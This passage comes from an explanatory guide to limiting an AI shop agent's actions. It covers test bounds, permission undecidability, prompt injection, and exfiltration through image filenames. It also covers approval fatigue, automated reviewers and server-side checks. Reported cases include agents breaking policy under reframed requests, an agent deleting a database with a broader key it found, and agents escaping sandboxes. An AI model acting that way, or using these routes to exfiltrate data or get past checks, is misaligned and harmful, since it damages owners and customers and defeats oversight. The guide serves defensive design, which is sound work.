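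The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the real ones. Mistral broke no rules on plain requests, but Yu and colleagues tested only 50 such scenarios, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Repeating the same scenarios would have added almost no information, because they set the models to choose the most likely output every time. The 6% bound also applied only to plain requests. When the request presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, Mistral broke the rules 76% of the time. Similarly, testing the simulated shop with 300 polite customers would reveal little about how the agent would respond to a customer with a forged board resolution.

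### Why the real shop may behave differently

An emulator model returns a plausible tool response, which may differ from the real one. If the shop's real price tool treats a blank price as zero, an emulator that has read only the tool's description might return an error instead. The agent would then correct its mistake in the simulation but give the product away in the real shop. Plaut found that the choice of emulator made little difference to the scores, as long as it was reasonably capable, but the study did not compare emulators with real services. The shop can avoid the problem for its own four tools by testing on a copy of the real software.

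Simulated customers are another weak point, because they only try tricks that the designers, or the model that wrote them, thought of. Real customers may also be easier to deal with than simulated ones. Yu and colleagues designed their requests as stress tests and expect violations to be rarer in routine use. Simulated failure rates can therefore be too high or too low, and the designers can't correct them until they have some real data.

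Test results also go out of date when someone changes the model, a tool or the prompt. Carlucci and colleagues point out that after a model upgrade, the company's monitoring still suits the old model.

A severe action should stay on the map even if the agent never takes it in testing. Suppose the agent sets all 200 prices to zero once in 30,000 runs. If each product then loses 300 a day, as in the earlier example, the shop loses 20,000 in the eight hours before the owner notices. At 1,000 runs a day, this happens about once a month and costs an average of 667 a day. A refund error that costs 5 and occurs in 1% of runs costs only 50 a day. Yet a test of 300 runs has a 95% chance of catching the refund error and only a 1% chance of catching the zero prices.

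The agent can set a price to 0.00 as long as the price tool accepts the call, no matter how many runs it completes without doing so. To make the action impossible, someone has to change the tool or its credential so that the call fails.

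## Can the list ever be complete?

Designers can only block actions they know about. For an agent with a few narrow tools, they can list every kind of call, as they did for the shop's price tool. They can't do this for an agent that has a command line or a web browser. With any agent, they may also miss harm from a combination of actions, from someone the agent persuades, or from a change after launch. A theorem from 1976 rules out a general method for checking whether permissions can spread. Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the possible effects of the agent's actions, so that a gap in the list does less damage.

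### One tool that can do almost anything

Suppose the shop's owner adds a tool that runs code, so that the agent can draw sales charts. The inventory gains one row, "run code: any program". The row is complete, but the designers learn almost nothing from it about what the agent could do with the tool, such as delete files, contact websites, or use the price key to delete products. A browser is similarly broad, because the agent can fill in any form on any site where it is logged in.

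Blocking dangerous programs one by one doesn't work, because people can write the same program in endless ways. A program that makes every product free could multiply each price by zero, subtract each price from itself, or copy a zero from a file. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) therefore defines a program as dangerous if it does the same thing as a known dangerous one, but no algorithm can recognise every such program.

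No algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program p and then, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. The agent does harm exactly when p finishes, so an algorithm that could predict the harm for every p could also tell whether every p finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell this for every program (the halting problem).

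Real agents have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that an algorithm can answer the question under those limits, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

These results concern the worst case and don't show that a typical agent is unpredictable. Three hundred clean test runs still put an upper bound on the failure rate, provided they resemble real use. *SoK* (2025), a review of how agents use their permissions, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the halting problem that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. Its example of an agent with permission to read email is more useful. The agent could summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, and both uses fit the same row of an inventory.

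### Harmless actions that do harm together

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

Language models can't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an attacker can put a command in a web page or an email. Willison named this technique prompt injection. If the agent has all three abilities, the command can make it fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

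The shop agent could have all three with its original tools. It reads customers' messages and can write to anyone, and its refund tool might return a customer's address with each receipt. Someone could pose as the owner's accountant and ask for the week's receipts. Reading a message, looking up a receipt and sending a reply are all planned actions, but together they would give a stranger the customers' addresses.

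Removing the message tool might not prevent data leaks, since Willison calls the ways of sending data out "almost limitless". For example, an agent that can load images from the web can request one from the attacker's site and put a customer's address in the filename. The attacker's server records the request even if the image doesn't exist.

Checking every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical. An agent connected to four servers with nine tools each has 36 tools, which form 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three, even without counting their order or arguments. Designers can use Willison's list as a shortcut, asking three questions about each tool, 108 in all, and checking whether the agent as a whole has all three abilities. But this only finds ways to steal data, so it would miss a low price combined with an unusually large order.

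Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured how often combinations of skills cause harm. Skills are packages of instructions and code that an agent can reuse. The researchers tested them in mock environments and counted a harmful result only if something in the environment changed, so a model that only described a harmful action didn't count.

In one test, an agent could have one skill that found things and another that acted on them. Harm was close to zero with either skill alone but reached 33.6% with both. In another, a security check approved something that the agent then installed, and the harmful outcome occurred more than 96.5% of the time on four of the five models. In a third, the agent saw advice or audit findings before deciding on a request. Its rate of risky approvals rose from 15.7%, already fairly high, to 27.0% with the added text.

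Xie and colleagues chose these combinations because they could do harm, so the rates don't show how often ordinary agents run into trouble. They define the risk of a sequence of skills as a × q, where a is the chance that the agent follows the sequence and q is the chance of harm if it does. If the shop agent follows a dangerous sequence in 2% of its tasks, and half of those end in harm, the risk is 1% per task. The designers could reduce that risk by making the sequence rarer or its last step safer.

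### Getting someone else to do it

An agent can also get around a limit by asking for help. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send emails and uses one to persuade the recipient to do something the agent isn't allowed to do. They add that the agent might hide the consequences from its user. They expect fixed restrictions to become less effective as agents grow more capable, especially if nobody trained the model to respect them.

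Suppose the shop's price tool rejects any price below 3. The agent could write to an employee who can edit prices by hand: "The price tool is broken, so please set product 17 to 0.00." The agent might have mistaken the limit for a fault, with no intent to deceive anyone.

Other agents can help in the same way. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes agents that divide a task among sub-agents, which may delegate parts of it again, so authority passes down a chain. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe as a group. Listing everyone the shop agent can contact is therefore not enough, because those people and programs can contact others.

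### Can a permission spread to someone who shouldn't have it?

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before language models. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might use, and each cell holds the rights it has. A small matrix for the shop might look like this:

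| | Price list | Supplier contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | own, read, change | own, read |
| Shop agent | read, change | none |
| Warehouse agent | read | read |

The system also has a fixed set of commands for changing the matrix. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a list of steps. Each step adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. For example, a command might let X give Y the right to read a file if X owns it.

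A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that didn't already have it. Leaks are often harmless, as when an owner shares a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted parties from the matrix before looking for leaks. With only the sharing command above, the shop agent could get the contracts from the owner. Once the designers remove the owner from the matrix, nobody left can share the contracts, so the agent can't get them.

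Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands and starting matrix. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a strip of cells. They represent each cell by a user, and each user owns the next one, which puts the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state.

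They then write commands that move these rights around exactly as the machine would change its symbols. When the machine needs more space, a command creates another user. One special right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether this right leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

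*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) reports two errors in other parts of the 1976 paper, but the main theorem stands. It also proves the same result for a question closer to what the shop's designers would ask, which is whether a particular user can ever get a particular right to a particular file.

### Systems for which someone can answer the question

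Some systems can still be checked despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues write that designers must consider restricted or individual cases. They compare the theorem to the known result that no algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous. People can still prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous.

Some restrictions help more than others:

- If no command can create users or files, an algorithm can always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. Five users, ten files and three kinds of right already allow 2^150 matrices, or about 10^45.
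- If each command performs only one step, an algorithm can also find the answer. Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic", because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.
- Banning deletion doesn't help. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a lecture on the theorem, notes that the question remains undecidable.

The take-grant model gives a much faster answer by fixing the rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, wrote that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so informal arguments often miss something an attacker can exploit. Their model represents permissions as arrows between users and files. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out four rules:

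1. Take: if X has the "take" right over Y, X can copy any right that Y holds.
2. Grant: if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X holds.
3. Create: X can create a new user or file and give itself rights over it.
4. Remove: X can give up its own rights.

Suppose the shop agent can grant rights to the warehouse agent but can't take any from it, and the warehouse agent can delete stock records. The shop agent could still gain the right to delete them through a folder. It can create the folder, with take and grant rights over it, and give the warehouse agent the right to put permissions there. If the warehouse agent puts its deletion right in the folder, the shop agent can take it out.

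More generally, if every party is a user who can act, X can get a right exactly when someone already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects X to that holder. Files complicate the conditions, but a computer can still check them in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

The test assumes that everyone cooperates, so Snyder adds a stricter test for theft, in which no original holder may hand over the right. Under this test, the shop agent cannot steal the deletion right, because the warehouse agent would have to hand it over. That is only partly reassuring, since a persuasive message might make a language model hand over the right. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of parties that must act, which is two here.

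The shop's designers can make the question even easier by giving the agent no way to create accounts or pass on permissions. They can then analyse its fixed permissions with a tool such as AWS's Zelkova. They would still have to consider harmful uses of those permissions, such as setting a price to zero, because the 1976 theorem concerns only who can get the right to change prices.

### Do designers need the whole list?

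Designers can avoid listing every dangerous action by using an allowlist, which permits only the actions the agent needs. Anything they forget to add stays blocked, so an omission usually causes inconvenience instead of harm. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as temporary authority, and proposes showing the agent only the tools its task needs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends narrow, temporary access that people can audit and withdraw.

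Designers can also limit effects, whatever action causes them. In the earlier pricing example, giving away all 200 products would cost the shop $60,000 a day. Suppose the warehouse software ships an order only if the shop has received at least the cost of the goods. That check would prevent the loss from a price of zero, a misplaced decimal point, thirty small price cuts in a row or $50,000 of invented store credit, without the designers having to think of each cause. It would also stop free replacements for damaged goods, so the owner would need a separate allowance for them.

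The designers can limit other effects too:

| Effect | Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The payment company pays out at most 200 a day in refunds | Large losses through refunds, whoever asks for them |
| Access | At least 35 of the 40 customer groups stay open | Excluding most groups, whatever the reason |
| Records | The agent can read only the order it is dealing with | Sending out the whole customer list |
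| Recipients | Messages go only to current customers and the owner | Direct price deals with rival shops |

The access limit reduces 1.1 trillion possible combinations of open and closed groups to 760,099. Nobody has to inspect the rest.

These limits also avoid the problem behind Franco and Gershenson's conclusion that filters, blocklists and allowlists can only be imperfect. The payment company only has to add up the day's refunds and compare the total with 200, which doesn't require understanding the agent's program.

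### When limiting the effects fails

An allowlist offers little protection if one of the tools on it is general-purpose. If the shop agent can run code and that code can reach the warehouse software, the agent might change the rule that checks payments. The limit has to operate somewhere the agent can't alter, and the credential for the warehouse software must not also give access to that place.

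The boundary may also be faulty. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems that their developers thought were closed to them. Shavit and colleagues had recommended running agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, and confining them to monitored network channels, but warned that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents. The designers should therefore try to get through the boundary themselves before launch, because a gap can reopen every route they thought they had closed.

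An agent can also cause harm while staying below the limit. One that gives away 200 a day in unjustified refunds never breaks the rule, but costs the shop 73,000 a year. A second limit, on the monthly total, would reduce the loss.

The most serious weakness is that designers can limit only the effects they think of. A spending cap doesn't help a customer whose refund never arrives, and a cap on losses doesn't catch a false promise. The list of effects is much shorter than the list of actions and so easier to check, but designers can leave things out of it, just as they can when they write an agent's objective. They are more likely to find what they have left out if they start from the people the agent affects, as in the hazard analysis.

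### Which changes should reopen the map?

A map that was accurate at launch can become wrong even if nobody at the shop changes the agent, because suppliers can change their own services. Railway made agents safer by adding a delay to deletions, but a supplier could just as easily remove one.

Agent products change quickly too. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for several plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. He also writes that OpenAI has been "furiously iterating" on ChatGPT Work since announcing it on 9 July. A map of either product made at its launch may include settings that no longer apply.

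The designers don't have to start again after every change, because different changes affect different parts of the map:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new version of an old one | Its arguments and effects, and its combinations with the other tools |
| A new credential, or wider permissions on an old one | What it really allows, and which tools can use it |
| A new recipient or another agent | What they can do if the agent asks |
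| A new source of text, such as suppliers' emails | Whether an outsider can now give the agent instructions |
| New instructions or a new goal | Which extremes the agent now has a reason to reach |
| A new model | How likely each harmful action is |
| A new rule at an outside service | Which calls it accepts, and whether anyone can undo them |
| Growth of the shop | Whether the limits still make sense |

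If the agent can run code, a more capable model may write programs the old one couldn't, so the designers should also reconsider what the agent can do in practice. The shop's growth also matters, because limits are often fixed numbers. If the shop expands from 40 customer groups to 80, a rule that 35 must stay open would let the agent close 45 instead of 5.

An unexpected action should also prompt a review of the map, even if a limit stopped it, because it may reveal a route that the designers missed.

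Some agents can change what they are able to do. For example, an agent that can install tools might gain several between two monthly reviews. The designers can remove its ability to install them. They can also have software compare the agent's tools and permissions with the approved list before each session, and refuse to start the agent if anything has changed.

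## Which actions should be removed, limited or sent for approval?

Designers can block an action, allow it freely, allow a smaller version of it, delay it, or require a person's approval. For most of the shop agent's actions, a limit built into the tool works better than asking a person, because people approve nearly all requests from agents. In experiments, they have approved many that they should have refused.

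### The six options

For each action on the map, the designers can:

1. remove the tool or permission, so the agent can't take the action at all
2. narrow the arguments, so the tool accepts only some values, such as prices above cost
3. cap the amount or the rate, such as 200 a day in refunds
4. delay the effect, so someone can cancel it first, as Railway now does with deletions
5. add an approval step, so the action waits until a person accepts it
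6. allow the action and record it

Shavit and colleagues also suggest making the agent stop at set intervals until a person reviews its work and restarts it. They propose recording the actions it may take without approval in a ledger that the user can check afterwards, and say these actions should be easier to reverse than the ones that need approval.

An approval step can let the user change an action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. In one, the user confirms the action. In the other, the user can change its details or add information before it runs. If the shop agent asked to close the shop to a customer group, the owner could shorten the closure to a week instead of rejecting it.

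### How to choose

The choice depends on how much harm the action could do, whether anyone can undo it, who bears the harm, how quickly someone would notice, and how much the action contributes to the task. IMDA gives a similar list, and Mondaq's summary of IMDA's framework adds how much error the field can tolerate and whether the agent handles sensitive data.

It makes sense to start with what the task requires. If the agent never needs an action, the designers can remove it without making the agent less useful for the task, even if the action is unlikely to cause harm. When an action is useful but does more harm in larger amounts, they can cap it and keep most of its value.

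Being able to reverse an action helps only if someone notices it in time. A 48-hour delay doesn't protect an owner who checks the shop once a week. It also matters who bears the loss. An owner can reasonably risk 200 of the shop's own money, but the customers never agreed to let the agent risk their addresses.

Approval suits actions that are useful but have serious consequences and are hard to undo, as long as they are rare enough for someone to examine each one properly. IMDA similarly describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.

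### Decisions for the shop agent

| Action | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move a price by up to 20% in a week, staying above cost | Allow and record | Frequent, useful and easy to reverse |
| Move a price further, or sell below cost | Approval | Rare, but sometimes right, as in a clearance sale |
| Sell at a new price | Stop sales of a product once orders at that price have lost 200 | The recorded cost may be wrong, and nobody can recall shipped goods |
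| Close the shop to a customer group | Approval, with at least 35 of the 40 groups always open | Customers bear the harm, and the agent rarely needs to do it |
| Refund up to 50, once per order | Allow, up to 200 a day in total | Customers need quick refunds, and the cap limits the loss |
| Refund more than 50 | Approval | Rare and costly |
| Leave a refund request unanswered | Pass it to the owner after two days | No limit on the agent's calls can prevent an omission |
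| Message a current customer | Allow after a ten-minute delay, and record | Too frequent for approval |
| Message anyone else except the owner | Remove | The task doesn't need it, and it allows price deals with rivals |
| Delete a product | Remove, by replacing the price tool's key with a narrower one | The task doesn't need it |

The 20% limit applies to the total price change over a week, so the agent can't get around it with many small cuts. A price of zero always needs approval.

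Closing a customer group should require the owner's approval. Although it is easy to reverse, the owner may not notice the harm for months, because customers who can't enter the shop don't appear in its sales figures. There are only 40 groups, so the owner should get few requests and spend little time on them.

Messages are the hardest to deal with. The agent could promise a customer a free product in ordinary words that a fixed rule would probably miss, and the owner can't read every message in advance. The refund cap and price rules limit what the agent can do to keep such a promise, but the shop may still have to honour it or disappoint the customer. The delay gives the owner a chance to stop a burst of similar messages, such as announcements that everything is free.

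### What a cap saves and what approval costs

Suppose the agent makes 500 price changes a day and one in 10,000 is badly wrong. That is one error every 20 days on average. If each error costs 20,000, the expected loss is 1,000 a day.

| Safeguard | Expected loss per day | Reviewing time per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | None |
| A cap that limits each error to 200 | 10 | None |
| Approval of every change, by a reviewer who never misses an error | 0 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

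At two minutes each, 500 approvals take 1,000 minutes, more than two people can work in a normal day. Without a cap, a perfect reviewer would save 60 an hour, which might justify the wages. With the cap, the same reviewer could save only 10 a day, or 0.60 an hour.

A cap can also stop good sales. If it wrongly halts a product twice a week, and each halt loses 50 in profit, that adds about 14 a day, which still brings the total to only 24.

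The owner doesn't need to know the error rate precisely. If one change in 100 were badly wrong, instead of one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 a day with the cap and 100,000 without it.

### Do people read what they approve?

The calculation assumed a reviewer who never misses an error, but real reviewers miss many. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and the figure had risen to 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

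Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying attention to them. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers also had less to lose than a shop owner, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic has an interest in the result too, because it was comparing the testers with auto mode, an automated check it was about to make the default.

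An independent experiment also found that people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

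Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. The money and files weren't real, so people may have been less careful than usual.

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study that did not test people, gives the example of one reviewer who reads each of five requests and another who is clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth. In Yan's experiment, a model let eight routine actions through for a second group, leaving only ten requests to review. This group accepted 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly more than the group that saw all 18. This suggests that people need more than a short list to make good decisions.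 However, 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue over a full day.

### Better approval requests

A request for approval may not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with both problems present in some cases.

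The request may also leave out what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside it. If the shop agent asks to "close group 12", the owner can't tell whether this is the first closure or the fifth. A better request would include the number of customers this closure shuts out (250), the total shut out so far including them (1,250), and the number of groups that would stay open (35).

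In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about these decisions. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Although self-reported, these habits support reserving approval for consequential actions. Salerno and colleagues also recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone.

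The owner could also approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users do seem to consider the plans, though they may reject one because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger. The shop agent could propose next week's prices in one list, and the price tool could accept only the prices the owner approved.

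Owners should check that approval still works after launch. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the May 2026 update to its framework added practices against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. The shop could occasionally send the owner a fake request, such as a price of 0.00 on a popular product, and record whether the owner refuses it. Checks are also useful because attackers may target reviewers. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attempts to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

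If the owner caught only 13.6% of pricing errors, requiring approval for all 500 changes would save 136 a day, not 1,000. At the 5% rate, it would save 50. These figures are rough, because a misplaced decimal point may be easier to spot than a dangerous command. The cap would still save 990 a day, and nobody would have to review the changes.

### Could software do the approving?

A second model can review the agent's requests in place of a person. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

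The check did less well on harmful actions that agents had attempted in real work. Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

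*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and observes that the only alternative to frequent permission requests is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control. The shop's caps avoid both because nobody has to judge individual actions.

### How many actions can nobody undo?

If irreversible actions are rare, the owner could approve each one and let software handle the rest. Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible seems to support this. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would send the owner eight approval requests.

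The figure probably doesn't apply to a shop. Anthropic notes that software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls and e-commerce for a few per cent at most. The sample also consisted of calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that made hundreds of small edits counted far more than one that sent a single payment. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, which makes most edits easy to undo.

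Messages to customers count as irreversible, and the shop agent sends them all day. Suppose it makes 500 price changes, sends 480 messages and issues 20 refunds. At least 48% of its actions would be irreversible, and approving the messages alone would take 16 hours at two minutes each. The owner therefore also has to consider how much harm each action could do, since most replies about delivery times can do little damage.

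In the same data, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved, which suggests that people already supervise many agents. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving each step is less practical.

### Narrow permissions or growing trust?

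Security specialists usually want agents to start with narrow permissions. Michelle Drolet, who heads the security firm Towerwall, argues in SC Media that the damage an agent can do is proportional to what it can access. She describes an employee who connects a chatbot to his company's shared drive and asks it to organise his files. The chatbot rearranges everyone's files, deletes apparent duplicates and archives active projects, although the task required access only to the employee's own files.

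Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions. His example is a malicious software package with instructions to fetch "model files" before running a test. The command looks routine but sends out private data. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

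Anthropic, by contrast, argues that models can handle more independence than people give them. It found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. It opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

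Anthropic sells agents, and it acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interrupting an agent also works only if the user can do it before the harm is done, and the PocketOS agent deleted its database in nine seconds.

Both sides agree that approving everything works badly. They disagree about how far an agent's record should count, and the answer depends on the action. Recall that after n clean runs, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n. Suppose the agent issues 20 refunds a day, each up to a cap of C, and the owner will accept an expected loss of 10 a day. If a failure costs the full amount of the refund, then:

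20 × (3/n) × C = 10, so C = n/6

The refund cap can be 50 after 300 correct refunds and rise to 500 after 3,000. The owner has to check that the refunds were correct, and should restart the count after a change of model. Customers may also make more false claims once larger refunds are available, so the agent's record at the lower cap may overstate how well it will perform at the higher one.

This approach doesn't work for closing customer groups. If the agent proposed three closures a month, collecting 3,000 examples would take 83 years. Tested reliability can justify looser limits on small, frequent actions, but it is a poor reason to stop requiring approval for rare, serious ones.

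### Who makes the choice?

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among the company that develops the model, the deployer and the user, who gives the agent its goals. In their example of the unwanted plane ticket, the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, and the user could have not given the agent authority to buy things. The airline could also have asked for a person's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

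The shop's owner has to set the minimum price, because the owner knows what product 17 costs and the model developer doesn't. The developer can train the model to ask when it is unsure or to prefer the least disruptive action, which the owner can't do. IMDA advises organisations to define such responsibilities clearly, both among their own staff and with outside suppliers.

If the owner buys a ready-made shop agent, the company that built it shares the deployer's role. It might set a default price range of 0.00 to 999.99 and expect each shop to narrow it. If the owner never opens the settings, the agent can give everything away, although neither party decided that it should. Leaving a permission at its default is still a choice, and the supplier and the owner share it.

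A supplier can also change a default later. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, but from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans began in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Users on those plans who had never opened the settings moved to auto mode without choosing it. Anthropic's data suggest that the change makes a typical user safer, but it may make someone who reads every request carefully less safe, as Anthropic acknowledged when it introduced the mode.

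Even people who set their own rules may put off the decision. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 66.8% of them. An "ask" rule is less cautious than it seems, because it leaves the decision to a moment when people tend to agree.

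The shop's designers can make these choices visible by recording each permission's default on the map, along with who accepted it and why. If a row lacks a name or a reason, nobody has decided on that permission, and it is safer to refuse the action until someone does.

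## How are the limits enforced, and what do they cost?

Designers can put a limit in the instructions to the model, in the definition of a tool, on the server that carries out the call, in the credential, or in an isolated environment around the agent. Instructions only make an unwanted action less likely, while the other four can make it fail. In tests, checks on tool calls stopped most, and sometimes all, attacks on agents but usually blocked some legitimate work too.

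### Five places for a limit

| Place | Example in the shop | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Never sell below cost" | Many careless calls | The model forgets the instruction, misreads it or lets a customer talk it round |
| Tool definition | A price tool with no way to delete products | Calls the tool can't express | Another tool reaches the same system |
| Server check | The shop's server refuses a price below cost | Forbidden calls, whatever led to them | The rule is wrong, or a call takes a route without a check |
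| Credential | A key that changes prices but can't delete products | Anything outside the key's permissions | The key is too broad, or the agent finds another one |
| Isolated environment | A code tool with no network connection | Contact with outside systems | The boundary has a gap, or the harm happens inside it |

A tool's definition is the name, description and list of arguments that the model receives. Leaving out the definition of a deletion tool blocks its use only if the software also refuses calls to tools the model wasn't given. Similarly, a minimum price in a definition is only an instruction to the model unless a program checks the value.

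A credential limits every tool that uses it, including code the agent writes, so the limit still applies when the agent bypasses the price tool. It usually can't control amounts, though, because a key that can change a price to 6.50 can generally change it to 0.00. It also fails if the agent finds a key with more permissions, as the PocketOS agent did.

Isolation suits the code tool that draws sales charts, because it can work on a copy of the sales figures without a network connection or keys. It wouldn't work for the price tool, which has to change prices in the real shop.

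Instructions are still worth writing because fewer of the agent's calls fail when they state the limits. They can also cover things like tone, which no rule about prices can express.

### Why an instruction influences an agent and a check binds it

A language model chooses its output according to probabilities that depend on all the text it has received. That text includes the instruction "Never sell below cost", but it also includes a customer's forged board resolution, which may outweigh the instruction. A check on the server runs after the model has produced its call. If the model tries to sell product 17 for 0.00, the check receives only the product number and the price, not the customer's story. It looks up the product's cost and rejects the sale.

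*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a program that turns a written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls. The test used τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. With the airline's policy in its instructions, an agent running on the open model Gemma 4 26B broke the policy in 234 of the 353 calls that changed something, or 66%. With the checks in place, it broke the policy in 3 of 116. In retail, the rate fell from 31% to 7%.

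The 66% partly reflects a strict reading of the policy, and it falls to 37% if one confirmation from a customer may cover a batch of changes. With the checks on, the airline agent made far fewer changes but became more likely to complete the same task in several consecutive attempts. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, broke the airline policy even more often without the checks, in 87% of such calls.

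NOMOS bases its checks on tool results and the user's own messages, never on what the agent claims. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, the check ignores that claim. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt, so an agent that retries a failed change has to ask again. The shop would need a stricter rule, because its users are customers, who might claim to speak for the owner. Approval should count only if it comes from the owner's account.

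### A price limit in code

A 10% cap on each price cut would not prevent a long run of small cuts like the one described earlier. After 22 cuts of 10%, a product that costs the shop 3 and originally sold for 6.50 would sell for 0.64, since 0.9^22 is about 0.098.

The check needs a floor that doesn't move with the price, and a limit on the total change over time:

```
set_price(product, new):
    lock this product's price
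    if new is blank, below 0.00 or above 999.99:
        refuse
    if the owner has approved exactly this product and price:
        use up the approval
        save new, record the call, stop
    cost = the product's cost in the owner's records
    if cost is blank or zero:
        refuse
    if new <= cost:
        refuse
    if new < 0.80 × the highest price in the last 7 days:
        refuse
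    if new > 1.20 × the lowest price in the last 7 days:
        refuse
    save new, record the call
```

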